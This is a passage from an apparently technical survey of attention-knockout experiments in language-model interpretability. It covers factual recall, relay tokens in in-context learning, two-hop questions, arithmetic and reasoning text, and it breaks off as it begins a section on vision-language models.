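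If the answer still doesn't change, either the source is irrelevant or another position holds the same information. Blocking the source together with the suspected duplicates can reveal whether the information is duplicated. Checking individual prompts also helps, because a block that raises the answer's probability on some prompts and lowers it on others can show no average effect.

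## Factual recall: from the subject to the last token

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout and other experiments to describe, in three steps, how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". Later studies have mostly confirmed that the prediction depends on the subject in middle and upper layers. The early relation stage and the respective roles of attention and MLP sublayers vary more from model to model.

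### Two stages

The main experiment used GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, with the queries and standard window widths given earlier. For each layer, Geva and colleagues separately blocked the last position from attending to the subject, to the other earlier positions, and to itself.

In both models, blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the non-subject positions lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this drop came in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information from the relation before it receives information from the subject, even though the subject comes first in a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by".

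Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as part of the relation, including words like "is" and "the". Blocking attention to these positions shows that the prediction depends on something there, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the meaning "owned by".

Word order could also affect the result, so Geva and colleagues split the queries into those that begin with the subject, such as "Siemiatycze is located in the country of", and those where it comes later, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in". The subject mattered in the same range of layers in both groups. When the relation words came first, blocking them did more damage, and the damage spread across all layers. They attribute this difference to a general dependence on the first token, whatever it is, discussed in a later section. When they did not block attention to the first position, both peaks were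 smaller but still present.

### What the last subject token contains

The test in the previous section that left one subject position open showed that GPT-2 relies mainly on the last subject token. For "Pietro Mennea", this token is "nea", which carries almost no information about the person by itself. The vector at that position must therefore have gained information as it passed through the layers.

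Geva and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what information the subject's last token had gained. They converted its vector at each layer into vocabulary scores, using the projection that the model applies after its last layer. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark".

They then measured this across the dataset. For each subject, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and collected the less common words, which gave about 1,100 candidate tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that appear in this set. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the last position.

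Little of this was present in the input embeddings (the vectors the model starts from). Even the best token of each subject's name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J.

The remaining sources are the attention and MLP sublayers. Geva and colleagues zeroed the output of one kind of sublayer at the last subject token, for 10 consecutive layers at a time. In GPT-2, removing early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They conclude that early MLPs are the main source of the related facts in the subject's vector.

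A word that often appears near a subject in Wikipedia doesn't necessarily correspond to a fact about it. For "Sukarno", the top tokens at layer 40 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

### Extraction

By the time the last position reads the subject, the subject's vector points to many related words, and only one of them answers the query. Geva and colleagues wanted to know whether attention picks out that word. They used the measure from the previous section, which compares the top token of the attention output $a_N^{\ell}$ at the last position $N$ with the model's final prediction:

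$$t' = \arg\max(E\,a_N^{\ell}), \qquad t^* = \arg\max(p_N^{L})$$

Here $E$ is the embedding matrix and $p_N^{L}$ is the probability distribution after the last layer $L$. An extraction event occurs in layer $\ell$ if $t' = t^*$. The extraction rate is the share of queries with at least one event. In GPT-2, the events clustered in the layers where blocking the subject had the largest effect.

They repeated the measurement with parts of the last position's attention blocked:

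| What the last position could read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the subject and itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Everything except itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |

Blocking the subject positions cut the rate by more than half in both models. In GPT-2, blocking the non-subject positions reduced it by about as much, which fits the idea that extraction combines the subject with a query held at the last position.

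Two rows make the table harder to interpret. When the last position could read only itself, the rate was still 32.9% in GPT-2. The model could hardly predict "Apple" that often if the last position never read the subject. Geva and colleagues refer back to the knockout from their main experiment, which blocks attention only in a window of layers, so information about the subject probably still reached the last position in other layers.

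Stopping the last position from attending to itself lowered the rate to 39.4%, even though the residual stream still carries that position's own vector forward. Some of the fall in every row may therefore come from a distorted attention output rather than missing information. The rate is also a strict measure, because the answer has to rank first out of about 50,000 tokens.

MLPs at the last position also extracted the answer, but less often than attention did. Their outputs had extraction rates of 31.3% in GPT-2 and 41% in GPT-J.

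### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues put these results together as follows:

1. In the early layers, MLP sublayers fill the vector at the last subject token with facts related to the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

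Knockout supports only part of each step:

| Step | Supported by knockout | Supported by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | The last subject token matters more than the other subject tokens | Its vector contains related words (projection); MLPs supply them (zeroed sublayers) |
| Relation transfer | Reading the non-subject positions matters in early layers | Vectors at these positions are usable very early (patching) |
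| Attribute extraction | Reading the subject matters in middle and upper layers | The attention output points to the answer (projection); some heads store the link (parameter analysis) |

In a patching experiment, Geva and colleagues fed early-layer vectors into the attention sublayers of later layers. Doing this at the subject positions reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, so extraction seems to need the enriched subject vectors. Patching the non-subject positions had a weaker effect.

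They also checked whether attention merely copies an answer that already stands out in the subject's vector. In extraction events, the answer ranked first in the attention output but about 1,000th on average when they projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary, so attention must help select the answer.

Some of the knowledge may be stored in the attention heads. Geva and colleagues multiplied token embeddings by each head's value and output matrices and checked which tokens scored highest. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". They found a head with the relevant mapping for only 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, but the method is approximate because a head normally receives vectors that already contain context, not bare embeddings.

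Nearly all the evidence about what intermediate vectors encode depends on projecting them onto the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this projection only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. They argue that approximation error alone is unlikely to explain the rise in the attributes rate, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection works better.

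The claim that the relation acts as a query has the least direct evidence. The knockout shows that the prediction depends on both the subject and relation positions, at different depths, but not that the last position uses information from the relation to search the subject.

### Several routes that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, propose that the subject and the relation often contribute to the answer independently. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", and other heads raise the scores of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" ends up with the highest score because both sets of heads raise it.

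They studied mainly Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023, with a method called direct logit attribution. A head's output is a sum over source positions, and the step from the residual stream to the logits is roughly linear, so each source's direct contribution to an answer $a$ can be computed separately. In the notation used earlier:

$$c_s(a) = \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s W_O \cdot u_a$$

where $u_a$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $a$ at the output, and the rescaling by layer normalisation is left out. Chughtai and colleagues found four mechanisms at the last position:

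- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution to the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. They fire whatever the prompt asks for, so one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers of the right type, such as a range of sports, almost regardless of the subject.
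- Mixed heads draw substantially on both.
- MLPs also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

This matters for how to read a knockout, because independent contributions can produce two drops that look like two steps of a single lookup. Suppose the heads add the following amounts to three logits:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
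| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these are the only candidates, "Italy" has a probability of 0.79. Removing either the subject heads' contribution or the relation heads' contribution lowers it to 0.47, a relative drop of about 40%, even though neither kind of head uses information from the other.

Chughtai and colleagues also found that relation positions often favour the correct answer in mixed heads, because information about the subject has already spread to them. Blocking the relation positions may therefore also remove part of the subject's contribution. They did not study this spread rigorously, but it could plausibly occur in any prompt where the relation follows the subject.

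The two accounts are partly compatible. Subject heads sometimes depend on the relation through their attention patterns, which is close to the querying that Geva and colleagues describe. Direct logit attribution would miss much of this because it measures only what a head adds directly to the output, not how earlier layers influenced where the head attends. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, hand-written dataset and counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the ten highest logits, so their prompts include some that the model would have completed differently.

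### Newer and multilingual models

Two studies repeated the knockout on newer models and in other languages. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion), with windows covering about 18% of the layers. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama-3.2-3B with a window of 6 layers.

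| Model | Where blocking the subject matters | Where blocking the relation or other non-subject tokens matters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Middle-upper layers | Earlier layers |
| XGLM | Later layers | Strongest early, but continues to the end |
| EuroLLM | Later layers | Two peaks, early and late |
| mT5-xl | Later layers | Two peaks, early and late |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Layers 10–20 | Layers 10–20 |

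In all of these models, factual recall depends on information flowing from the subject to the last position in the middle or later layers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* found a similar dependence in Mamba (covered in a later section). The clean separation between an early relation stage and a later subject stage is less well supported.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the two ranges overlap almost completely. This may be partly because Lu and colleagues blocked only hand-marked relation words, such as "religion", whereas Geva and colleagues blocked every non-subject token before the last. A range of ten layers could also hide a difference of two or three layers between the peaks.

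Other evidence from Lu and colleagues does point to an order. They applied the logit lens to the last position and found that a word for the relation ranked first at layer 16 in 43.3% of English prompts. The English answer ranked first more often from layer 15 onward, with a peak at layer 21. These results support the relation-transfer step more directly than the knockout does, because they show what the last position contained.

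For prompts in the other five languages, the relation word ranked first at layer 16 in only 32.7% of cases, although the knockout curves looked very similar. The curves show which layers the model relies on, and they can match even when the transfer succeeds less often.

mT5 is a special case because it has a separate encoder, which processes the prompt before the decoder starts to write. Fierro and colleagues blocked the decoder's access to the encoder's final vectors. These stay the same throughout the decoder, so, as they point out, the decoder has no need to read the relation and the subject at different depths. In a decoder-only model, the subject's vector is still changing while the last position waits to read it.

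#### Disagreement over the sublayers

Fierro and colleagues also measured extraction and found that, for most languages in XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs often extracted the answer without any earlier extraction by attention. In English, attention dominated, as it had in GPT-2. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several correct answers, likewise found that, at the last position, attention mattered most in middle layers and MLPs in late layers. Attention may carry the subject's information to the last position, where MLPs help promote the answer.

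The enrichment step is also disputed. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts. They set whole attention or MLP outputs to zero at the last subject token, five layers at a time, rather than blocking edges. They then counted how many of the model's 50 top output tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject.

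In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, removing early MLP outputs caused a large drop, as the three-step account predicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing early attention outputs also caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual knowledge in attention.

Their other results make this conclusion less secure:

- They also replaced the outputs of selected layers with outputs from a run on a noisy prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced the effect they were measuring by 84% for MLPs and by only 8% for attention. Choe and colleagues think that information got around the replaced attention outputs, but the result is also what one would expect if MLPs did most of the work.
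- Llama-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models in the zeroing test, so the difference does not follow model families neatly.
- A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

Early attention could be essential in Qwen without storing facts. Attention at the last subject token also combines the parts of the name, for instance by carrying information from "Beats" to "Music", and the model needs the combined name to retrieve facts about the right company. Blocking only the edges between subject tokens would test this more precisely than removing the whole attention output.

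### Correct answers without a recalled fact

A model can also give the right answer without knowing the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model could complete with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. They inspected the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and judged that 510 probably rely on such shortcuts. They also judged that the model probably hadn't memorised the facts behind 365 of the queries, because few people look up the subjects on Wikipedia. (The two groups may overlap.)

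Geva and colleagues drew their GPT-2 queries from the same set, so their averages probably mix several processes. When the model guesses from the name, information must still move from the subject to the last position, but that information could be "Swedish-sounding" rather than a stored birthplace.

Saynova and colleagues built separate datasets for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They used invented names to isolate shortcuts, because a model can't have memorised anything about them. To count as exact recall, an answer had to be correct, appear among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, show no sign of a known shortcut and concern a popular subject.

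Their causal tracing and information-flow results differed between the four kinds. The results for exact recall confirmed that middle-layer MLPs are important, while guesses and shortcuts relied heavily on late MLPs at the last position. This supports the enrichment step for exact recall, the case it is meant to explain, but only 191 distinct facts met the exact-recall criteria for GPT-2 XL.

Information can also flow from the subject to the last token when the model answers incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the attention contribution from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, the contribution was large both for correct answers and for false answers that the model associated with the subject. It was smaller for false answers without that association. These measurements come from normal runs in which no attention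 was blocked, but they suggest that a large contribution from the subject is a poor sign that an answer is true.

### When the answer is already in the prompt

Many applications retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, used knockout to compare the two situations in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for this technique.)

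They took 1,209 factual queries and had GPT-4 write five short passages of context for each. The answer appeared exactly once, in the first passage. For the query "Eavan Boland was born in", for example, the context stated that she was born in Dublin. They then blocked the last position from reading either the subject in the query or the answer in the context:

| Block on the last position | Llama 2 | Phi-2 |
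|---|---|---|
| Subject, no context in the prompt | about −95% | nearly −60% |
| Subject in the query, with context | less than −5% | less than −5% |
| Answer in the context | −20% | −25% |

When the prompt included context, the subject in the query hardly mattered. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models take a shortcut, relying mainly on the context and making minimal use of stored knowledge.

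The drop from 95% to under 5% could have other explanations. The context also names the subject, so the last position could get the same information from there. The prompt also told the model to use the context and "not prior knowledge", so the experiment is a poor guide to what models do without that instruction.

Blocking the answer left 75–80% of the original probability in place, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that the last position relies solely on the context. Information about "Dublin" may have reached the last position through later tokens in the context or through the query. The model may also have recalled the answer from memory, since the context always agreed with the true answer. Blocking the subject and the answer together would help to separate these explanations. So would a context that gives a false answer, because the output would then show which source the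 model had used.

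## Tokens that gather and pass on information

If researchers block the last position from attending to a word and the model still gives the same answer, another token may have passed the information on. Such a relay token gathers information from earlier positions, and later positions then attend to it. In factual recall, the last subject token is a relay. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", "Music" attends to "Beats", and "by" attends to "Music". Similar relays appear in prompts that teach a task by example and in two-step questions, while simple arithmetic seems to need hardly any.

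### Identifying a relay with two blocks

Suppose a researcher suspects that position M relays information from a source S to a target T. Two blocks test the two halves of the route, and a third tests the direct alternative:

1. Stop M from reading S in early layers.
2. Stop T from reading M in late layers.
3. Stop T from reading S in any layer.

If M is the main relay from S to T, stopping M from reading S or T from reading M should damage the answer, while stopping T from reading S directly should do little. Swapping the layers used for the first two interventions tests whether M reads S before T reads M. If so, stopping M from reading S in late layers should hardly matter because T has already read M, and stopping T from reading M in early layers should hardly matter because M doesn't yet hold the information from S.

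| M cannot read S (early) | T cannot read M (late) | T cannot read S (all layers) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Large drop | Little change | M relays information from S |
| Large drop | Little change | Little change | M gathers the information, but T gets it from another position that has read M |
| Little change | Large drop | Large drop | T reads S and M separately |
| Little change | Large drop | Little change | T needs M itself; S is irrelevant or its information takes another route |
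| Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | T probably uses both the relay and direct reading |

Even the first row isn't conclusive, because T may be using M for information about M's own word. Running the first two blocks together helps. If each alone lowers the answer's logit by 2 and both together also lower it by about 2, they probably cut the same route. If both together lower it by about 4, they probably remove two separate contributions.

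Most studies run only one or two of these blocks and rely on other methods for the rest.

### Label words in in-context learning

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters. A prompt might contain a favourable review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", an unfavourable one followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and a new review followed by "Sentiment:". *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the label words, here "Positive" and "Negative", gather information from the examples in shallow layers and pass it to the last position in deep layers.

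To test the first half of the claim, they blocked attention from the label words to all earlier tokens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, in either the first 5 or the last 5 layers. The prompts came from four datasets (sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion) and usually had one example per class. They used 1,000 test inputs per dataset and averaged the results over five random seeds.

Label loyalty and word loyalty measure how closely the blocked output matches the normal one. Label loyalty is how consistently the model predicts the same label in both runs. Word loyalty is the overlap between the five most probable words in each run, calculated as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two lists that share three words therefore score 3/7, or 0.43.

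Blocking attention in the first 5 layers changed the outputs substantially, while blocking it in the last 5 had little effect. Isolating randomly chosen other words also had little effect, so the change is less likely to come from disrupting attention in general. The pattern held with different numbers of blocked layers and with two examples per class. It also held in LLaMA-33B on the sentiment task with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", where the model was given eight examples per class and reached 83% accuracy.

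This block cuts the label word off from the example, but also from the template words, any earlier examples and the first token. Loyalty only compares the model's outputs with and without the block, so the results include prompts that the model got wrong. GPT-2 XL's normal accuracy was 15% on the emotion dataset, which has four classes.

#### Evidence for the second half

Wang and colleagues used the attention from the last position to each label word to predict which label the model would output. In deep layers, this prediction had an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is only a correlation, because they did not block attention from the last position to the label words.

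Their compression experiment is better evidence. They processed the examples once, stored the vectors of only some positions from every layer, and let the test input read those instead of the full examples:

| What the test input could read | GPT-2 XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Stored vectors of label and template words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Stored vectors of template words and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
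| The same, using the best of 20 random sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Label and template words as plain text, without the examples | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The stored label vectors did better than the bare label words, so they must contain information from the examples. But in GPT-J the best random set came within about 3 points, which suggests that other words hold much of the same information. The template words ("Review:", "Sentiment:") were also essential. Without them, the model gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than the labels.

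Another experiment used four extra examples per class to learn a multiplier for the attention that each label word receives. This raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. The output clearly depends on how strongly the model attends to the label words, although training the multipliers may also have created behaviour that the original model didn't have.

#### Examples that read each other

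Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether this kind of relay is enough by itself. They gave Gemma-2 2B examples of five tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and kept only three kinds of edge:

- from each example's input to its own output ("Peru" to "Lima")
- from each output to the separator where the model makes its prediction
- from the new input to that separator.

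The keys and values on all other edges between different parts of the prompt were replaced with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. This removes the content but keeps the information that the prompt is a list of pairs.

The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals. When the prompt had ten examples, adding edges between examples, mostly from each example to the next, raised accuracy to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. The same sets of edges also worked in the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

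The outputs therefore do relay information, but on some tasks that information also depends on previous examples. The edges from those earlier examples became crucial when Bakalova and colleagues chose examples that fitted two different tasks.

They also tested what information the outputs pass on. Accuracy held up when the final separator attended to outputs from other valid examples of the same task, but largely collapsed when the outputs came from mismatched pairs. In these tasks, the relays seem to carry the rule that connects inputs to outputs rather than the particular words.

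#### What a label token stores

Classification with made-up labels is different, because the model has to copy one of the labels from the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts like this, such as ones where "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows unpleasant ones. They used activation patching on three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

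In Qwen3-4B, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer. The value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21–29 accounted for 86% of this effect. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the measure by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the measure by only 0.08 nats.

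A label token stores both the class of its sentence, which determines whether the last position attends to the token, and the label itself, which the last position copies. Attention knockout removes the key and the value together, so it cannot separate the effects of these two pieces of information.

The timing differs from the 2023 account. Gao and Gao found that about twenty heads in layers 10–23 write the sentence's class into the label token, well after the first five layers. The difference may come from the models. But Wang and colleagues blocked only runs of layers that started at the first layer or ended at the last, so they could not have located a peak in the middle. Blocking the early layers may also have stopped the label words from picking up basic context that later layers need.

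The reading is spread over many heads. Removing the outputs of twenty reading heads lowered the measure by 0.74 nats, while removing any single one lowered it by at most 0.09. The reading also depends on repetition. With one example per class, the model retrieved the right made-up label about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six. When no label appeared twice, one of the main reading heads put 91% of its attention on the first token, so blocking the label tokens on such a prompt might change nothing.

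### Register tokens in a small trained model

A label word has its own content, so blocking access to it always removes more than the information it has gathered. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found relay tokens that mostly avoid this problem. They trained a 6-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 16-node trees. Each prompt lists the tree's connections, then the goal and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal. The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

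The model works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the last position receives information about the goal, and the position of each connection's second node receives information about the first node. Each of the five remaining layers can then move one step up the tree, from a node to its parent.

Longer paths need another mechanism, which uses positions whose content the task doesn't need, such as commas, or whose content the model has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each one traces a path upwards from some other node before the model has read the goal. The last position then joins these paths to its own. For example, if it holds B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the joined path is A→E→B→C→G.

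One experiment used attention knockout to find which register tokens mattered for a given tree. It blocked the last position from attending to them in the final two layers, by which point those tokens had computed their parts of the path.

The main causal test instead replaced the register tokens' vectors after layer 4 with vectors from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, a minimal effect at five steps and a significant effect beyond that. So the register tokens matter when the last position runs out of layers, as the proposed mechanism predicts. A linear classifier could also recover the expected piece of the path from the register tokens' vectors, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1.

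Both interventions test only the second half of the route. Testing the first half would require blocking the register tokens from attending to the list of connections. This model learned a single artificial task, so it is unclear whether large language models do anything similar.

### Two-hop questions

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. The prompt never mentions Lennon, so the model has to work out this intermediate entity internally. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where and when this happens in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

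They built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For instance, if a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite getting each of the two facts right separately.

To find the intermediate entity, they used a method called Patchscopes. They copied the vector at "Imagine" into another prompt, designed to make the model describe what the vector represents, and checked whether the model named John Lennon. The model named the intermediate entity for 46–75% of the questions it had answered correctly. They used the same method to look for "Yoko Ono" at the last position.

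To test whether information moves between the two positions, they blocked the last position from reading "Imagine" in windows of 7 layers. They also checked whether the intermediate entity showed up at the last position. The average layers for correctly answered questions were:

| Model | Total layers | Intermediate entity first found at "Imagine" | Information first detected passing to the last position | Final answer first found at the last position |
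|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

The order is the same in all six models, which supports the view that the model resolves the first hop at "Imagine", passes the result on, and then resolves the second hop at the last position. Here the "Imagine" token adds knowledge as well as passing it on, since "John Lennon" comes from the model's parameters.

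The knockout result alone is harder to judge. Biran and colleagues counted information as passing if the knockout or either of two decoding methods detected it. At least one method did so for 78–97% of the correctly answered questions, but these figures don't show how many the knockout would have found alone. A 7-layer window also covers 22% of a 32-layer model but only 9% of the 80-layer one. Finally, stopping the last position from reading "Imagine" blocks information about the song as well as the singer.

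The other half of the relay test would block "Imagine" from attending to "performer". Without that word, the "Imagine" position would lack the information that the model needs to retrieve the singer rather than, say, the year of release. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the relations enter the process.

#### Why the model sometimes fails

When the model answered incorrectly, the intermediate entity generally appeared later and information moved earlier to the last position. In LLaMA 3 8B, the entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average for incorrect answers, compared with 8.9 for correct ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop.

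The earlier movement may partly reflect how it was measured. For correct answers, a block counted as having an effect only if the model stopped giving the right answer, but for incorrect answers, any change in the generated text counted, which is easier to cause.

They tested the explanation by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position, which gives the model more layers to process it. For 32–66% of the incorrect answers, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs to try, so some of these successes may be luck.

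### Mental arithmetic

Given "42 + 20 − 15 =", a model could compute 62 at the position of "20" and pass it on. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether models need such intermediate results when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. They restricted the computation in three stages:

1. In the first layers, they replaced the vectors with averages that preserve which token is at each position but remove what it has picked up from the rest of the prompt.
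2. In a few middle layers, they let the last position read the other positions.
3. In the remaining layers, the last position had to finish the calculation alone.

The restricted models kept high accuracy on various arithmetic tasks. The last position can apparently collect the numbers in a few layers and do the calculation, so these problems don't require subtotals at other positions, although the unrestricted model may still compute some.

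In two-hop questions, by contrast, an earlier position does part of the computation. This may be because retrieving "John Lennon" takes several layers and can begin as soon as the model has processed "Imagine", while a short sum needs little preparation.

### Sentences in reasoning text

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence of this reasoning at a time. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence, which let them map which sentences depend on which.

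In one example, a model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasons that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20 bits. It then converts the number to decimal, calculates that it needs only 19 bits, and has to explain the discrepancy. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count. Blocking attention to individual sentences can show whether the explanation draws on the first calculation, the second or both.

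Across this and two other methods, Bogdan and colleagues found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on the rest of the text. These were typically sentences in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

#### Scoring a fixed text or letting the model continue

Researchers can test the effect of blocking a sentence in two ways. Bogdan and colleagues fed the finished text through the model again with the sentence blocked and recorded how each prediction changed. The other way is to block the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.

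Suppose blocking attention lowers the probability of the original next word from 0.9 to 0.6. If the text is fixed, the researchers record the change and then supply the original word. If the model continues the text freely, it writes a different word in 40% of runs, and everything after that may change too.

A fixed text allows a comparison at every token and needs only one blocked run per sentence. But the model wrote the later words while it could still read the blocked sentence, so they may contain information from it that no attention block can remove from the text. If a later sentence repeats the decimal value 419,430, the model can read it there even when the original calculation is blocked in every layer. A small effect therefore doesn't mean that the blocked sentence was unimportant.

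Free continuation includes these knock-on effects, but different runs soon stop matching word for word, so researchers have to compare final answers over many samples. The model may also redo the missing calculation and reach the same answer, even though the original reasoning relied on the blocked sentence.

Bogdan and colleagues did use free continuation, but with a different intervention. They replaced a sentence with one of a different meaning, sampled 100 continuations and compared the final answers. If their results differ from those of blocking attention, the difference could come from either the intervention or the way the text continues.

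### Function tokens

Articles, prepositions and punctuation marks have little content of their own and occur every few words, so they could pass information from one to the next through ordinary text. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this idea in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* by increasing attention to these function tokens instead of blocking it. They added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the attention scores of all function tokens, in every layer and head.

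The results were mostly negative:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement.
- LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, by up to 5 percentage points, but this rests on two random seeds.
- OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40–90 tokens, for a net effect of about zero.

It isn't entirely clear what these points measure, because the paper uses "degradation" both for attention that falls with distance and for worse predictions.

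Dangal and Shakya report that attention to function tokens rose by 16–24%, which they checked only for tokens five positions back. This is surprisingly little. If function tokens hold a share $F$ of a head's attention, adding $\delta$ to their scores multiplies their weights by

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1 + F(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

With $\delta = 2$ and $F = 0.3$, the weights should rise by a factor of 2.5. For them to rise by only 20%, function tokens would already have to hold about 80% of the attention. The reported figure may be an average that includes other tokens, or the bias may not have worked as intended.

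Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they receive. This is compatible with function tokens acting as relays. If later positions already get enough information from a relay, increasing their attention to it may not help, and doing so takes attention away from other tokens.

A separate experiment replaced prepositions with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. Replacing prepositions did more damage at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, 7 of 20 in GPT-2 and none of 21 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so only OPT-1.3B seems to depend on prepositions in particular. However, replacing a word removes both its own meaning and any information it has gathered. Blocking attention from the prepositions to earlier text would separate the two effects, because the words themselves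 would stay in place.

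## From images to text and actions

Most models that process images and text have a separate image encoder, which cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. These vectors enter the language model as a block of tokens before the question. In LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, every image takes up 576 positions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its higher-resolution successor, LLaVA-1.6, used about 2,022 tokens for the image and about 11 for the question.

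Researchers therefore block whole sets of positions and name the routes by the kind of input:

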